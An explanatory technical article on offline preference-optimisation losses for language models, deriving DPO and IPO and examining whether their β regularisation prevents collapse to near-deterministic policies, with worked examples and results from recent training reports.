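# Offline preference-optimisation losses for language models and whether their regularisation prevents greedy policies

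## How a loss on human comparisons trains a language model directly

Offline preference optimisation trains a language model on stored judgements about which of two responses to a prompt is better. A person, or often now another model, makes each judgement. The training loss depends on the probabilities that the model gives to the two responses, and gradient descent on that loss updates the model. Developers need no separate scoring model, and the model being trained generates no text during training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known method of this kind, DPO, as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

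DPO has a parameter, β, that sets the strength of regularisation. Larger values are meant to keep the trained model closer to the model it started from. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) argued that this regularisation can fail and leave a model with nearly all its probability on a single response. They proposed another loss, IPO, to prevent that. (They write τ for β.) Researchers have since added many more losses with similar aims, but how well any of them prevents this collapse in a real language model is harder to determine than the formulas suggest.

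### Policies and stored comparisons

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. For any prompt x, the model therefore defines a probability distribution π(y|x) over all possible responses y, which researchers call a policy, a term from reinforcement learning. Response probabilities are tiny, so researchers work with their logarithms. For example, a response of 50 tokens, each with probability 0.4, has a probability of about 10⁻²⁰, and the natural logarithm of that probability is about −46.

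Preference training usually starts from a model that has already learned to follow instructions by imitating example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A frozen copy of this starting model serves as the reference policy, π_ref. Rafailov and colleagues use the SFT model that generated the stored responses when it is available. Otherwise, they fine-tune a model on the preferred responses alone, which brings the reference closer to the data.

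A stored comparison consists of a prompt x, a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l (w and l stand for winner and loser). It records which response one person preferred, but not how much better that response is or how many other people would have agreed.

"Offline" means that the set of comparisons is complete before training begins. As the policy changes during training, it may start producing responses that no annotator ever compared, and an offline dataset provides no correction. Online methods instead draw new responses from the current policy during training and obtain fresh judgements on them. Azar and colleagues treat the offline case as a bandit problem, the standard model of a single choice among actions. The prompt is the situation, a response is an action, and the learner has only a log of past comparisons to learn from.

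### From comparisons to a reward

To learn from comparisons one needs an assumption about where they come from. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. Every response has a numerical reward r(x, y), and the probability that an annotator prefers y₁ to y₂ is a sigmoid of the difference in rewards:

p(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

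Equal rewards give a probability of one half. A difference of 1 gives 73%, a difference of 3 gives 95%, and no finite difference gives 100%. Only differences matter, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the predictions. The model also assumes a consistent order among responses. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that real annotators can break this assumption by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A when a different quality decides each comparison.

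In RLHF, developers first fit a reward model, a neural network that outputs r(x, y), by minimising −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over the stored comparisons. They then train the policy to

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) ),

where E is an average over prompts and over responses drawn from the policy itself. The second term is the KL penalty. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π moves probability onto responses that the reference finds unlikely. Because the average runs over the policy's own responses, a response that the policy has begun to favour adds to the cost whether or not it occurs in the data.

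Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety in the output, which might otherwise collapse onto single high-reward answers. The second stage is cumbersome because text consists of discrete tokens, so developers cannot differentiate the objective directly. They typically use a reinforcement-learning algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which repeatedly samples from the policy during training.

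### Deriving the DPO loss

DPO rests on the fact that this objective has an exact solution. Dividing it by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation, for each prompt, of

E[ log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) − r(x, y)/β ], with y drawn from π.

Now define a new distribution, in which each response keeps its reference probability multiplied by an exponential of its reward:

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ).

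The partition function Z(x) is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. Rewriting the quantity above in terms of π_r gives KL(π ‖ π_r) − log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on π, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when its two distributions are identical, so the optimal policy is π_r.

This formula also shows the effect of β. If two responses are equally likely under the reference and their rewards differ by 1, the optimal policy at β = 1 makes the better one e¹ ≈ 2.7 times as likely as the other. At β = 0.1 the factor is e¹⁰, about 22,000. As β grows without limit, the factor tends to 1 and the policy approaches the reference.

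Nobody can use the formula as it stands, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues turned it round. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log( π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x).

The intractable term depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so β · log Z(x) appears once with each sign and cancels:

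p(y_w ≻ y_l | x) = σ( β · log[ π_r(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ] − β · log[ π_r(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ] ).

The probability of a human judgement now depends on nothing but the optimal policy and the reference. What remains is to put the trainable policy π in the place of π_r and choose it so that the recorded judgements are as probable as possible. That is maximum likelihood, and its loss for one comparison is

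L_DPO = −log σ( β · log[ π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ] − β · log[ π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ] ).

The implicit reward of a response is β · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). The chosen reward is the implicit reward of the chosen response, which is positive when that response is more likely under π than under π_ref and negative when it is less likely. The margin, ρ, is log(π/π_ref) for the chosen response minus log(π/π_ref) for the rejected one. In this notation, the loss is −log σ(βρ).

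Rafailov and colleagues prove that using rewards of the form β · log(π/π_ref) does not limit which preferences or optimal policies can be represented. If two reward functions differ only by an amount that depends solely on the prompt, they predict the same preferences and lead to the same optimal policy. Every family of rewards related in this way contains exactly one member of the form β · log(π/π_ref). Fitting the policy therefore amounts to fitting a reward model, with the language model as the scoring network.

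### One comparison worked through

Suppose β = 0.1 and the log-probabilities of two responses are as follows (the figures are invented).

| Response | Log-probability, reference | Log-probability, policy | Log-ratio | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −42.0 | −40.0 | +2.0 | +0.20 |
| Rejected | −40.0 | −45.0 | −5.0 | −0.50 |

The margin is 2.0 − (−5.0) = 7.0, so βρ = 0.7. The policy implies a probability of σ(0.7) ≈ 0.67 that an annotator prefers the chosen response, and the loss is −log 0.67 ≈ 0.40. At the start of training, the policy and reference are identical, so both implicit rewards are zero, the implied probability is one half and the loss is log 2 ≈ 0.69. The loss would also be 0.40 if the chosen response's log-probability had fallen by 1 and the rejected response's by 8, because the margin would still be 7.0, but the chosen response's implicit reward would then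 be negative.

β sets how large a margin ρ is needed to express a given degree of preference; the loss has no separate KL penalty. If annotators chose y_w over y_l in 80% of many repeated comparisons, the average loss on that pair would be lowest where σ(βρ) = 0.8, or βρ ≈ 1.39. The margin would then be about 13.9 at β = 0.1 and about 2.8 at β = 0.5, so the larger β keeps the relative probability of the two responses much closer to its value under the reference model. If annotators chose y_w every time, no finite margin would minimise the loss.

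Each gradient step raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected response, with a weight of β · σ(−βρ). The weight is 0.05 at the start and about 0.033 in the example. It shrinks as ρ grows, so pairs that the implicit reward still orders wrongly have the most influence. Rafailov and colleagues compared this with a cruder loss that raises the log-probability of one response and lowers that of the other without this weight. On summarisation prompts, the cruder loss produced a model that repeated single words over and over.

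Rafailov and colleagues first tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters. In a film-review task, where a sentiment classifier stood in for the true reward, DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence from the reference model. On summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as judge, DPO beat the human-written summaries about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best. In the dialogue task, DPO's win rate fell slightly late in training. Rafailov and colleagues asked whether this was over-optimisation, in which outputs get worse while the training objective keeps improving, but left the question open.

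### Greedy policies

A greedy policy puts nearly all its probability on one response, regardless of the probabilities the reference model assigns, so sampling from it returns the same answer almost every time. This differs from greedy decoding, which generates text by taking the most likely token at each step and can be used with any model, including one whose distribution is broad.

A greedy policy is bad for most uses because it gives only one answer per prompt, and many prompts have a large number of good answers. Raheja and Pochhi note that if 60% of people prefer one style of answer and 40% another, a policy that always gives the majority's favourite does nothing for the minority. A greedy policy also overrides the reference, which holds most of what the model learned from far larger bodies of text, on the basis of a comparatively small set of comparisons. Each comparison can also rest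 on very few judgements. Azar and colleagues give the example of a response that people would prefer 80% of the time. With three independent judgements, there is a 51% chance (0.8³) that all three favour it, which makes the preference look unanimous. Language-model datasets often hold just one judgement per pair, so every preference in them looks unanimous.

The KL-regularised objective rules out complete collapse as long as rewards are finite. Its optimum multiplies reference probabilities by finite positive factors, so any response that has nonzero probability under the reference model keeps a nonzero probability. Without the penalty, the optimal policy gives the highest-reward response probability one. A small β can still bring the policy close to that, as the factor of 22,000 above shows, but this concentration results from a setting that the developer chose and can change.

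### When DPO and reinforcement learning share an optimum

Under certain conditions, DPO leads directly to the policy that RLHF would have reached. The reference must give every response a positive probability, since otherwise the log-ratio is undefined. The policy must be free to take any distribution, but a real network shares parameters across responses, so it cannot adjust one without affecting others. Azar and colleagues give the standard condition on the preferences, which is that the Bradley-Terry model fits them perfectly and RLHF uses the reward function that minimises the Bradley-Terry loss.

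In an appendix they show that this last condition is stronger than necessary. Even when no set of rewards reproduces the preferences exactly, the two methods have the same optimal policy, provided that the Bradley-Terry loss has a minimum at finite rewards and that RLHF uses those rewards. The first requirement excludes cases where the loss keeps falling as some reward goes to infinity. The simplest such case is a single pair on which every annotator agrees, which is not unusual when each pair is judged only once.

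A response that appears in no comparison has no term of its own in the DPO loss. Many different policies can therefore reach the same minimum, and the loss does not distinguish the one that RLHF would produce from the others.

Even where all the conditions hold, they concern only the optimal solution. Raheja and Pochhi stress that DPO's KL constraint applies at that solution and does not act on the policy during training. Developers tend to stop after a single pass through the data, so they usually release a policy that has not reached the optimum.

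### Who uses these losses now

DPO spread quickly. In *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Lambert lists Zephyr-β, Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 2 and 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models whose developers used it or a variant. He judges that reinforcement learning performs slightly better in controlled comparisons, and he expects the rise of reasoning models, which depend mainly on reinforcement learning, to draw investment back to it. Both remain in use so far, at least among developers who publish their training recipes. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data, lists SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning as the typical components of post-training.

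The Allen Institute for AI's open models follow that sequence. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes SFT, then preference tuning partly on the model's own responses, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. *Olmo 3* (2025) keeps preference tuning between SFT and reinforcement learning for both its reasoning model and its ordinary chat model.

The meaning of β depends on the form of the loss. Standard DPO sums log-probabilities over all the tokens of a response. A length-normalised variant divides each response's log-ratio by its number of tokens. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses this variant with β = 5 to fine-tune an OLMo 2 model. For two responses of 100 tokens each, β = 5 in this variant has the same effect as β = 0.05 in standard DPO, so it does not imply regularisation fifty times stronger than the common β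 = 0.1.

Plain offline DPO is also still in use. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes one pass over more than 100,000 pairs at β = 0.1, for writing, instruction following and safety. For safety, the developers first considered using refusals written by people as the chosen responses. The model assigned low probability to such text, and training on it made the model refuse too often and lose other skills, so they used refusals written by the model instead. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) also places DPO directly after SFT, with separate preference datasets for models of different sizes. *Thomson* (2026) drops the separate SFT stage and adds a supervised element to DPO where a task needs it, on the grounds that stored pairs teach things like output format more efficiently than reinforcement learning.

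Other developers apply the DPO loss to responses generated during training instead of a fixed dataset. *Ministral 3* (2026) uses online DPO as the last step for its reasoning models, after reinforcement learning, with a reward model scoring the answers after the reasoning text is removed. The *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) also uses online DPO, to avoid a mismatch between stored responses and the current policy's outputs.

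The most direct comparison of offline and online DPO is in *Apertus 1.5* (2026), on a Swiss family of open models. Starting from the same 8-billion-parameter SFT model, offline DPO left the score on IFEval, an instruction-following test, almost unchanged (80.2 before, 80.0 after), while online DPO raised it to 86.1. On Multi-IF, a related test, the score rose from 74.0 to 77.2 with offline DPO and to 81.4 with online DPO. The developers credit online DPO's advantage to training on the model's own responses. That is plausible, but their online recipe also uses a different judge from the one that scored the offline pairs. For the 70-billion-parameter model, online DPO alone produced short and brittle answers, so they first ran a length-normalised offline stage at β = 25, then online DPO.

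## Why DPO's loss can make a policy deterministic

DPO and RLHF have the same optimal policy only if the Bradley-Terry loss has a minimum at finite rewards. Azar and colleagues base their criticism of DPO on cases where no such minimum exists. They argue that when every recorded judgement on a pair favours the same response, no value of β keeps the optimal policy near the reference. Their argument holds for the exact optimum, but developers stop training well before reaching it.

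### An objective that covers both methods

Azar and colleagues start from an objective that contains preference probabilities and no rewards. Let μ be the distribution that produced the stored responses, and let p(y ≻ y′|x) be the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers y to y′. Take any non-decreasing function Ψ from probabilities to real numbers. Training should then

maximise E[ Ψ( p(y ≻ y′|x) ) ] − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) ),

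where y comes from the policy and y′ from μ. Responses that beat the stored ones more often score higher, and Ψ sets how much each winning probability is worth.

Averaging over y′ leaves one number per response, g(y) = E[ Ψ( p(y ≻ y′|x) ) ]. This number takes the place of the reward in RLHF, so the solution has the same form as before:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp( g(y)/β ).

DPO corresponds to Ψ(q) = log( q/(1 − q) ), the log-odds, which is the inverse of the sigmoid. Under the Bradley-Terry model, p(y ≻ y′|x) = σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) ), so applying Ψ to the preference probability gives r(x, y) − r(x, y′). Then g(y) is r(x, y) minus the average reward of the stored responses. That average is the same for every y, so it cancels when the probabilities are normalised, leaving the RLHF optimum, which is also the DPO optimum.

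Log-odds rise very steeply near 0 and 1, and they are infinite at a probability of 1. Raising a winning probability from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.41 to the log-odds, and so does raising it from 0.99 to 0.9933. Azar and colleagues suggest that few people would want to reward those two improvements equally.

### Unanimous preferences

Suppose everyone prefers y to y′. The Bradley-Terry model gives this preference a probability of 1 only if the reward gap r(x, y) − r(x, y′) is infinite. The optimal policy multiplies the reference odds of y′ against y by exp(−gap/β). With an infinite gap, this factor is zero for every finite β.

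*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula for the optimal policy when a share α of annotators prefers the chosen response. The policy's odds of chosen against rejected are the reference model's odds multiplied by (α/(1 − α))^(1/β). This factor is finite for a strong preference but grows without bound as the preference approaches unanimity (α = 1).

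| Share preferring the chosen response | Factor at β = 0.1 | Factor at β = 1 | Factor at β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58 | 1.5 | 1.04 |
| 80% | about 1 million | 4 | 1.15 |
| 99% | 9 × 10¹⁹ | 99 | 1.58 |
| 100% | infinite | infinite | infinite |

For shares below 100%, β works as intended, and at β = 10 the policy stays close to the reference. At β = 0.1, a common setting, even an 80% preference produces a factor of about a million, so the exact optimum is close to deterministic between the two responses unless the reference strongly favours the rejected one. A larger β would undo that, but with a 100% preference, changing β has no effect.

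If no labels in the data conflict, the DPO loss has no minimum at any finite margin, so minimising it drives the margin towards infinity, however weak the underlying preference. Conflicting labels give the loss a finite minimum. If two annotators disagree about a pair, the loss is lowest at ρ = 0. A cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A also keeps the minimum finite, because the three margins must add up to zero and so cannot all be positive.

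### One label looks like certainty

Azar and colleagues consider the problem worse with finite data. In their example of an 80% preference, a single label favours the worse response 20% of the time. When it does, the DPO loss drives the better response's relative probability towards zero.

Three independent labels are unanimous in about 52% of cases. The other 48% are split and have a finite optimum, though an inaccurate one. A 2–1 vote implies a preference of 67%, which at β = 0.1 corresponds to a margin of 6.9 instead of the 13.9 that matches the true preference. With ten labels, 11% of such pairs would still be unanimous for the better response.

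More labels per pair would give a better estimate of the preference, but they are rarely available. When Chen and colleagues wrote, the vast majority of preference datasets either used one rater per pair or published only the aggregated verdict. A majority verdict doesn't show whether the vote was 2–1 or 3–0.

### Where the probability goes

An infinite margin does not determine which responses gain the probability that the rejected one loses. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) examine this in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, using a simplified setting with no prompts, no response in more than one pair, and a separate policy parameter for every response. Each margin can therefore change without affecting the others. Every pair adds a positive term −log σ(βρ) to the loss, where ρ is the pair's margin, and this term approaches zero only as ρ goes to infinity.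 All the margins therefore go to infinity at the optimum, for any β above zero.

Fisch and colleagues then show that an optimal policy must give the rejected responses a total probability of zero and each chosen response a probability above zero, however small. For example, if the only possible responses are one that was chosen, one that was rejected and one that no annotator saw, an optimal policy could give almost all the probability to the unseen response.

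| | Chosen | Rejected | Unseen | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Policy A | 0.999 | 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.001 | 32.2 |
| Policy B | 0.43 | 4.3 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.57 | 32.2 |
| Policy C | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻²⁰ | almost 1 | 32.2 |

All three policies have the same DPO loss at any given β, and each approaches an optimum as the rejected response's probability shrinks. Policy A is the greedy policy that Azar and colleagues describe. Policy B removes the rejected response and keeps the other responses in the same proportions as the reference policy. Policy C is also greedy, but it puts nearly all its probability on a response that nobody judged and almost never produces the one the annotator preferred.

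So the loss permits a deterministic policy here but requires one only when the comparisons eliminate every alternative. This happens in the three-response experiments of Azar and colleagues, where the data rank all the possible responses. A text dataset covers a tiny fraction of the possible responses to a prompt, so the looser result of Fisch and colleagues seems to fit language models better. They also argue that their assumptions are more realistic than they look, since real datasets have one or a few labels per pair and policies have far more parameters than there are pairs.

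They also describe a case in which gradient descent moves towards something like policy C. The policy is a bag-of-words model, in which a string's probability depends only on how often each word occurs in it. Suppose the chosen response is "the soup is very good" and the rejected one is "the soup is very bad". Training raises the weight of "good", lowers that of "bad" and leaves the weights of the shared words unchanged. The five-word string that gains most is "good" repeated five times. If training continues long enough, that string takes nearly all the probability among five-word strings, and the probability of the chosen sentence tends to zero. A real language model takes word order and context into account, so the example proves only that training can reach such an outcome from an ordinary starting point.

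### What an explicit reward model changes

RLHF fits its reward model to the same labels with the same logistic loss, so the optimal reward gap for a unanimous pair is infinite too. Azar and colleagues attribute RLHF's apparent robustness to the regularisation of reward models in practice, which leaves them underfitted. The rewards stay finite, so the KL penalty can still limit how far the policy moves from the reference. If the fitted reward gap for a unanimous pair is 3, the optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of the preferred response over the other by e^(3/β), which is 20 at β = 1 and 1.35 at β = 10. DPO has no separate reward model, so it loses this protection. Fisch and colleagues restore it by training the policy on the outputs of an explicit reward model.

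The comparison is somewhat uneven because the reward model stopped short of its optimum, while the DPO policy reached its own. DPO's implicit rewards are also finite whenever training stops. A more durable difference is that RLHF lets developers decide how far to fit the reward model and then choose β for the policy separately, whereas in DPO, β and the length of training jointly determine the margin. RLHF also computes its KL penalty on the policy's own samples, so the penalty would grow if the policy drifted towards policy C's unseen response.

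### β and the speed of training

Fisch and colleagues write that β can limit how fast the optimiser approaches the degenerate solution but cannot change the destination. How much the speed matters can be calculated for two responses that are equally likely under the reference, with one label and a free parameter for each response. If t is the number of gradient steps times a small learning rate, the margin follows

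e^(βρ) + βρ = 1 + 2β²t.

| β | Probability of the chosen response at t = 52 | t needed to reach 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99% | 52 |
| 1 | 99% | 51 |
| 10 | 72% | 4.5 × 10¹⁷ |

At β = 10, the loss has fallen to about 0.0001 by the time the chosen response reaches a probability of 72%, so almost no gradient remains. Training ten times longer would raise that probability only to 76%. With plain gradient descent, a large β therefore keeps the policy near the reference in any run of feasible length, although the limit is the same as for a smaller β. Adam, the usual optimiser, scales small gradients up, which can shorten the delay considerably. The results for β = 0.1 and β = 1 hardly differ in this example, because the smaller β needs a larger margin to lower the loss but also produces smaller gradients.

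### Early stopping and shared parameters

Azar and colleagues accept that early stopping can curb this kind of overfitting. The best theoretical support comes from work on logistic regression in general. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) studies noisy labels in a model with at least as many effective parameters as training examples, which can fit every label, including the wrong ones. As gradient descent continues, the weights grow without limit and the predicted probabilities become badly calibrated, meaning they no longer match the true frequencies. If training stops at the right time, the predicted probabilities approach the true ones as the dataset grows.

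Wu and colleagues also compare early stopping with an explicit penalty on the squared size of the weights. For a broad class of problems that includes logistic regression, the two methods give similar sequences of solutions. At matched strengths, the ratio of the weight vectors' lengths is between 0.585 and 3.415, and the angle between them is at most 45 degrees.

DPO is a logistic regression of this kind if the policy's log-probabilities are linear in its parameters, apart from the normalising constant. In that case, because training starts at the reference, early stopping acts much like a penalty on the distance from the reference's parameters. This regularises the policy, but not in the same way as the KL penalty in the RLHF objective. The theory is only suggestive for real policies, because language models are not linear and Wu and colleagues assume normally distributed features for their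 calibration results.

In the linear model, all the examples share the same weights, but the margins still diverge. If some change to the weights gives every pair a positive margin, making that change larger increases all the margins at once. This weakens the defence of DPO that a real network cannot push each margin to infinity independently because it shares parameters across responses. Sharing parameters helps only if the network cannot fit all the labels, for example because it cannot tell apart similar pairs with opposite labels. Those pairs then act like repeated judgements that disagree.

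Choosing when to stop is difficult because the stopping time in the theory depends on the true weights, which are unknown. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it does not give a practical algorithm. Fisch and colleagues also point out that stopping early enough for pairs of similar responses leaves pairs with more distinct responses underfitted, because in their bag-of-words model the chosen response loses probability faster when it resembles the rejected one.

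The loss on held-out comparisons is not a reliable signal of output quality either. When Chen and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, for one pass through the data, its win rate as judged by GPT-4 began to fall while the held-out loss was still improving.

### Training runs of ordinary length

Measurements by Chen and colleagues confirm that normal training of language models ends far from the optimum. They checked how often a trained policy gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. For Zephyr-7B-DPO, an open chat model, the figure was 42% on the AlpacaFarm validation data, whereas perfect optimisation would have given 99% (the median over a range of β values). Dividing log-probabilities by response length, so that longer responses are not at a disadvantage, raised the model's figure only to 54%.

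They also followed Pythia 2.8B through five epochs of DPO on a dataset of human judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness. At the point of lowest validation loss, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference ordered wrongly. The margins could still have been substantial. If the reference makes the rejected response e²⁰ times as likely as the chosen one, for example, a margin of 15 leaves the order unchanged. But the results do show that the policies were nowhere near the infinite margins in the theory.

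In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 64,000 pairs with β = 0.1 and a peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. After one epoch, the margin was positive on essentially every training pair. A model of this size can evidently fit all the labels in such a dataset, so parameter sharing gives it little protection against collapse. Yet the chat scores were best after three epochs. One likely reason is the low learning rate, which lets each weight move by only about 0.0015 in total over three epochs. The scores would also miss some kinds of collapse, because the benchmarks rate one answer per question, and a policy that always gave the same good answer to a given question would do well.

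A high β may have slowed training in *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (2024), which used DPO to teach a 7-billion-parameter model to avoid a topic when told to. At β = 0.5, the success rate rose from 65.6% to 80.2% in the first epoch, then to 81.2% and 82.8% in the next two. The paper suggests that the high β explains the small later gains, which fits the calculation above. But it reports no run at a lower β for comparison, and the success rate may already have been near its ceiling.

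Longer training on noisy labels produces the overfitting that the theory predicts. *LatentCP-DPO* (2026) trained a half-billion-parameter model for up to 16 epochs on data with 20% of the labels reversed. Between epochs 4 and 8, plain DPO's training loss fell from 0.328 to 0.114. Even a policy that matched every true preference could not get below 0.50 without memorising which labels were reversed, so the trained policy was already memorising errors by epoch 4. Over the same period, the loss on clean test pairs rose from 0.682 to 0.734, and test accuracy fell from 57.1% to 54.1%. An untrained policy has a loss of 0.693, so by epoch 8 the policy's implied preference probabilities were worse than with no training, although it still ordered slightly more than half of the test pairs correctly.

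## IPO: a squared loss with a finite target

DPO's optimum can ignore β because log-odds are infinite at a probability of 1. Azar and colleagues therefore replace log-odds with a function Ψ that stays finite. They choose the identity, Ψ(q) = q, which gives identity preference optimisation (IPO) its name. Training should now

maximise E[ p(y ≻ μ|x) ] − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) ),

where y comes from the policy and p(y ≻ μ|x) is the probability that an annotator prefers y to a response drawn at random from the data distribution μ. Call this probability the win rate of y. Raising a win rate by 0.1 is worth the same wherever it starts.

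The win rate takes the place of the reward in the RLHF objective, so the optimal policy has the familiar form:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp( p(y ≻ μ|x)/β ).

Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so the exponential lies between 1 and e^(1/β). The optimal policy can therefore change the reference odds between two responses by a factor of at most e^(1/β), even when annotators are unanimous. That limit is 1.1 at β = 10, 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. Any bounded Ψ imposes a similar limit.

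### From win rates to stored labels

Reinforcement learning could optimise this objective with the win rate as the reward, but developers would first have to estimate win rates and then sample from the policy throughout training. Azar and colleagues derive a loss on stored pairs instead. Write ρ(y, y′) for the margin between any two responses to the same prompt, whichever of them won. Taking the logarithm of the optimal policy's odds removes the normalising constant and leaves one equation for each pair:

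ρ(y, y′) = [ p(y ≻ μ) − p(y′ ≻ μ) ] / β.

A policy that satisfies all these equations is the optimal policy. To solve them together, one can minimise the average squared error,

The IPO loss is L(π) = E[ ( ρ(y, y′) − [ p(y ≻ μ) − p(y′ ≻ μ) ]/β )² ], where y and y′ are drawn independently from μ.

The win rates are still unknown. Azar and colleagues replace their difference with a single label I, which is 1 if the annotator preferred y and 0 otherwise:

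E[ ( ρ(y, y′) − I/β )² ].

This looks wrong for an individual pair. If the data contains only two responses, equally common, and everyone prefers the first, their win rates are 3/4 and 1/4, since a response compared with itself wins half the time. The difference is 1/2, but the label is always 1 when the better response comes first.

The errors cancel because each pair also appears in the opposite order, with the label 0. Let a(y) = log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), so that ρ(y, y′) = a(y) − a(y′). When the squares are expanded, the only policy-dependent terms that can differ between the two losses are the products of ρ with the label in one and with the win-rate difference in the other. Both products have the same average, E[ (2p(y ≻ μ) − 1) · a(y) ]. This calculation requires y and y′ to be independent draws from the same distribution, which makes the average win rate one half.

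A stored comparison therefore enters the loss twice, once in each order:

½ [ (ρ − 1/β)² + ρ² ] = ( ρ − 1/(2β) )² + 1/(4β²),

where ρ is again the margin of the chosen response over the rejected one. The last term is constant, so the loss for one comparison is

L_IPO = ( ρ − 1/(2β) )².

Training regresses the margin to a target of 1/(2β). A gradient step widens the margin when it is below the target and narrows it when it is above, whereas DPO's gradient never changes sign. The conference version of the paper multiplies the loss by β, while the November 2023 preprint by Azar and colleagues does not. This factor changes the size of the gradients but not the location of the minimum. The initial gradient with respect to the margin has size 1 at every β with the factor and 1/β without it, so a smaller β also means larger steps under plain gradient descent when the factor is omitted.

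### What the target does to a preference

If two responses are equally likely under the reference and everyone prefers the first, the optimal IPO policy gives the first a probability of σ(1/(2β)), which is 0.51 at β = 10, 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.99 at β = 0.1. DPO's optimum gives it a probability of 1 in all three cases. β therefore determines how strongly the optimal IPO policy favours the first response, but a common setting such as 0.1 still makes the choice between the two nearly deterministic.

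β has little effect on how fast IPO gets there. With a free parameter for each response and the version of the loss without the extra factor, the margin under plain gradient descent follows ρ(t) = (1 − e^(−4t))/(2β), where t is again the number of steps times a small learning rate. By t = 1 it has covered 98% of the distance to the target at any β. DPO at β = 10 was still far from its limit at t = 52.

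When annotators disagree about a pair, IPO's loss is lowest at the weighted average of their opposing targets. If a share α of annotators prefers the first response, this average is a margin of (2α − 1)/(2β), compared with log(α/(1 − α))/β for DPO. At β = 0.1, the margins are as follows.

| Share preferring the first response | DPO margin | IPO margin |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 3.0 |
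| 99% | 46.0 | 4.9 |
| 100% | infinite | 5.0 |

At the same β, IPO moves a pair on which all annotators agree as far as DPO moves a pair on which 62% agree. Equal values of β therefore don't mean equal regularisation, and a test that runs both methods at β = 0.1 regularises IPO much more strongly than DPO.

With only one label per pair, IPO cannot distinguish a preference of 60% from one of 99%. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) criticises IPO for using the same target on every pair. The target is too large for pairs where a reward model finds little difference between the responses, and it keeps the policy from learning a larger gap on pairs with an obvious winner. A wrong label still does harm, because a flexible policy will learn a margin of 1/(2β) in the wrong direction, but IPO limits the size of this error and DPO does not.

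IPO's target is a change relative to the reference, so reaching it does not guarantee that the chosen response becomes likelier than the rejected one. Chen and colleagues prove that a policy with zero IPO loss still ranks a pair wrongly if the reference's log-odds for the chosen response are below −1/(2β). At β = 0.1, this applies to any pair whose rejected response is more than 148 times as likely as the chosen one under the reference. They suggest setting a separate target for each pair according to the reference's log-odds, though this would weaken the pull towards the reference where it most strongly favours the response that annotators rejected.

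*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) shows that in the linear setting where DPO is a logistic regression, IPO is an ordinary linear regression. A linear regression that can fit every label has solutions with finite weights, and gradient descent converges to one of them. IPO therefore does not need early stopping to keep its margins finite, although stopping early can still help it avoid fitting noisy labels.

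### When the minimum is unique

Azar and colleagues prove that the optimal policy π* is the only local or global minimum of L(π). The theorem assumes that the data distribution μ and the reference policy give positive probability to the same set of responses, and it applies only to policies that are positive on that set.

In the proof, every response y has a free logit s(y), which a softmax turns into a probability. As a function of these logits, the loss is a sum of squares μ(y)μ(y′)(s(y) − s(y′))² plus linear and constant terms. It is therefore convex, and it curves upwards in every direction except the one that raises all the logits equally, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. The loss is not generally convex in the weights of a neural network, so the theorem does not guarantee that training a language model will find π*.

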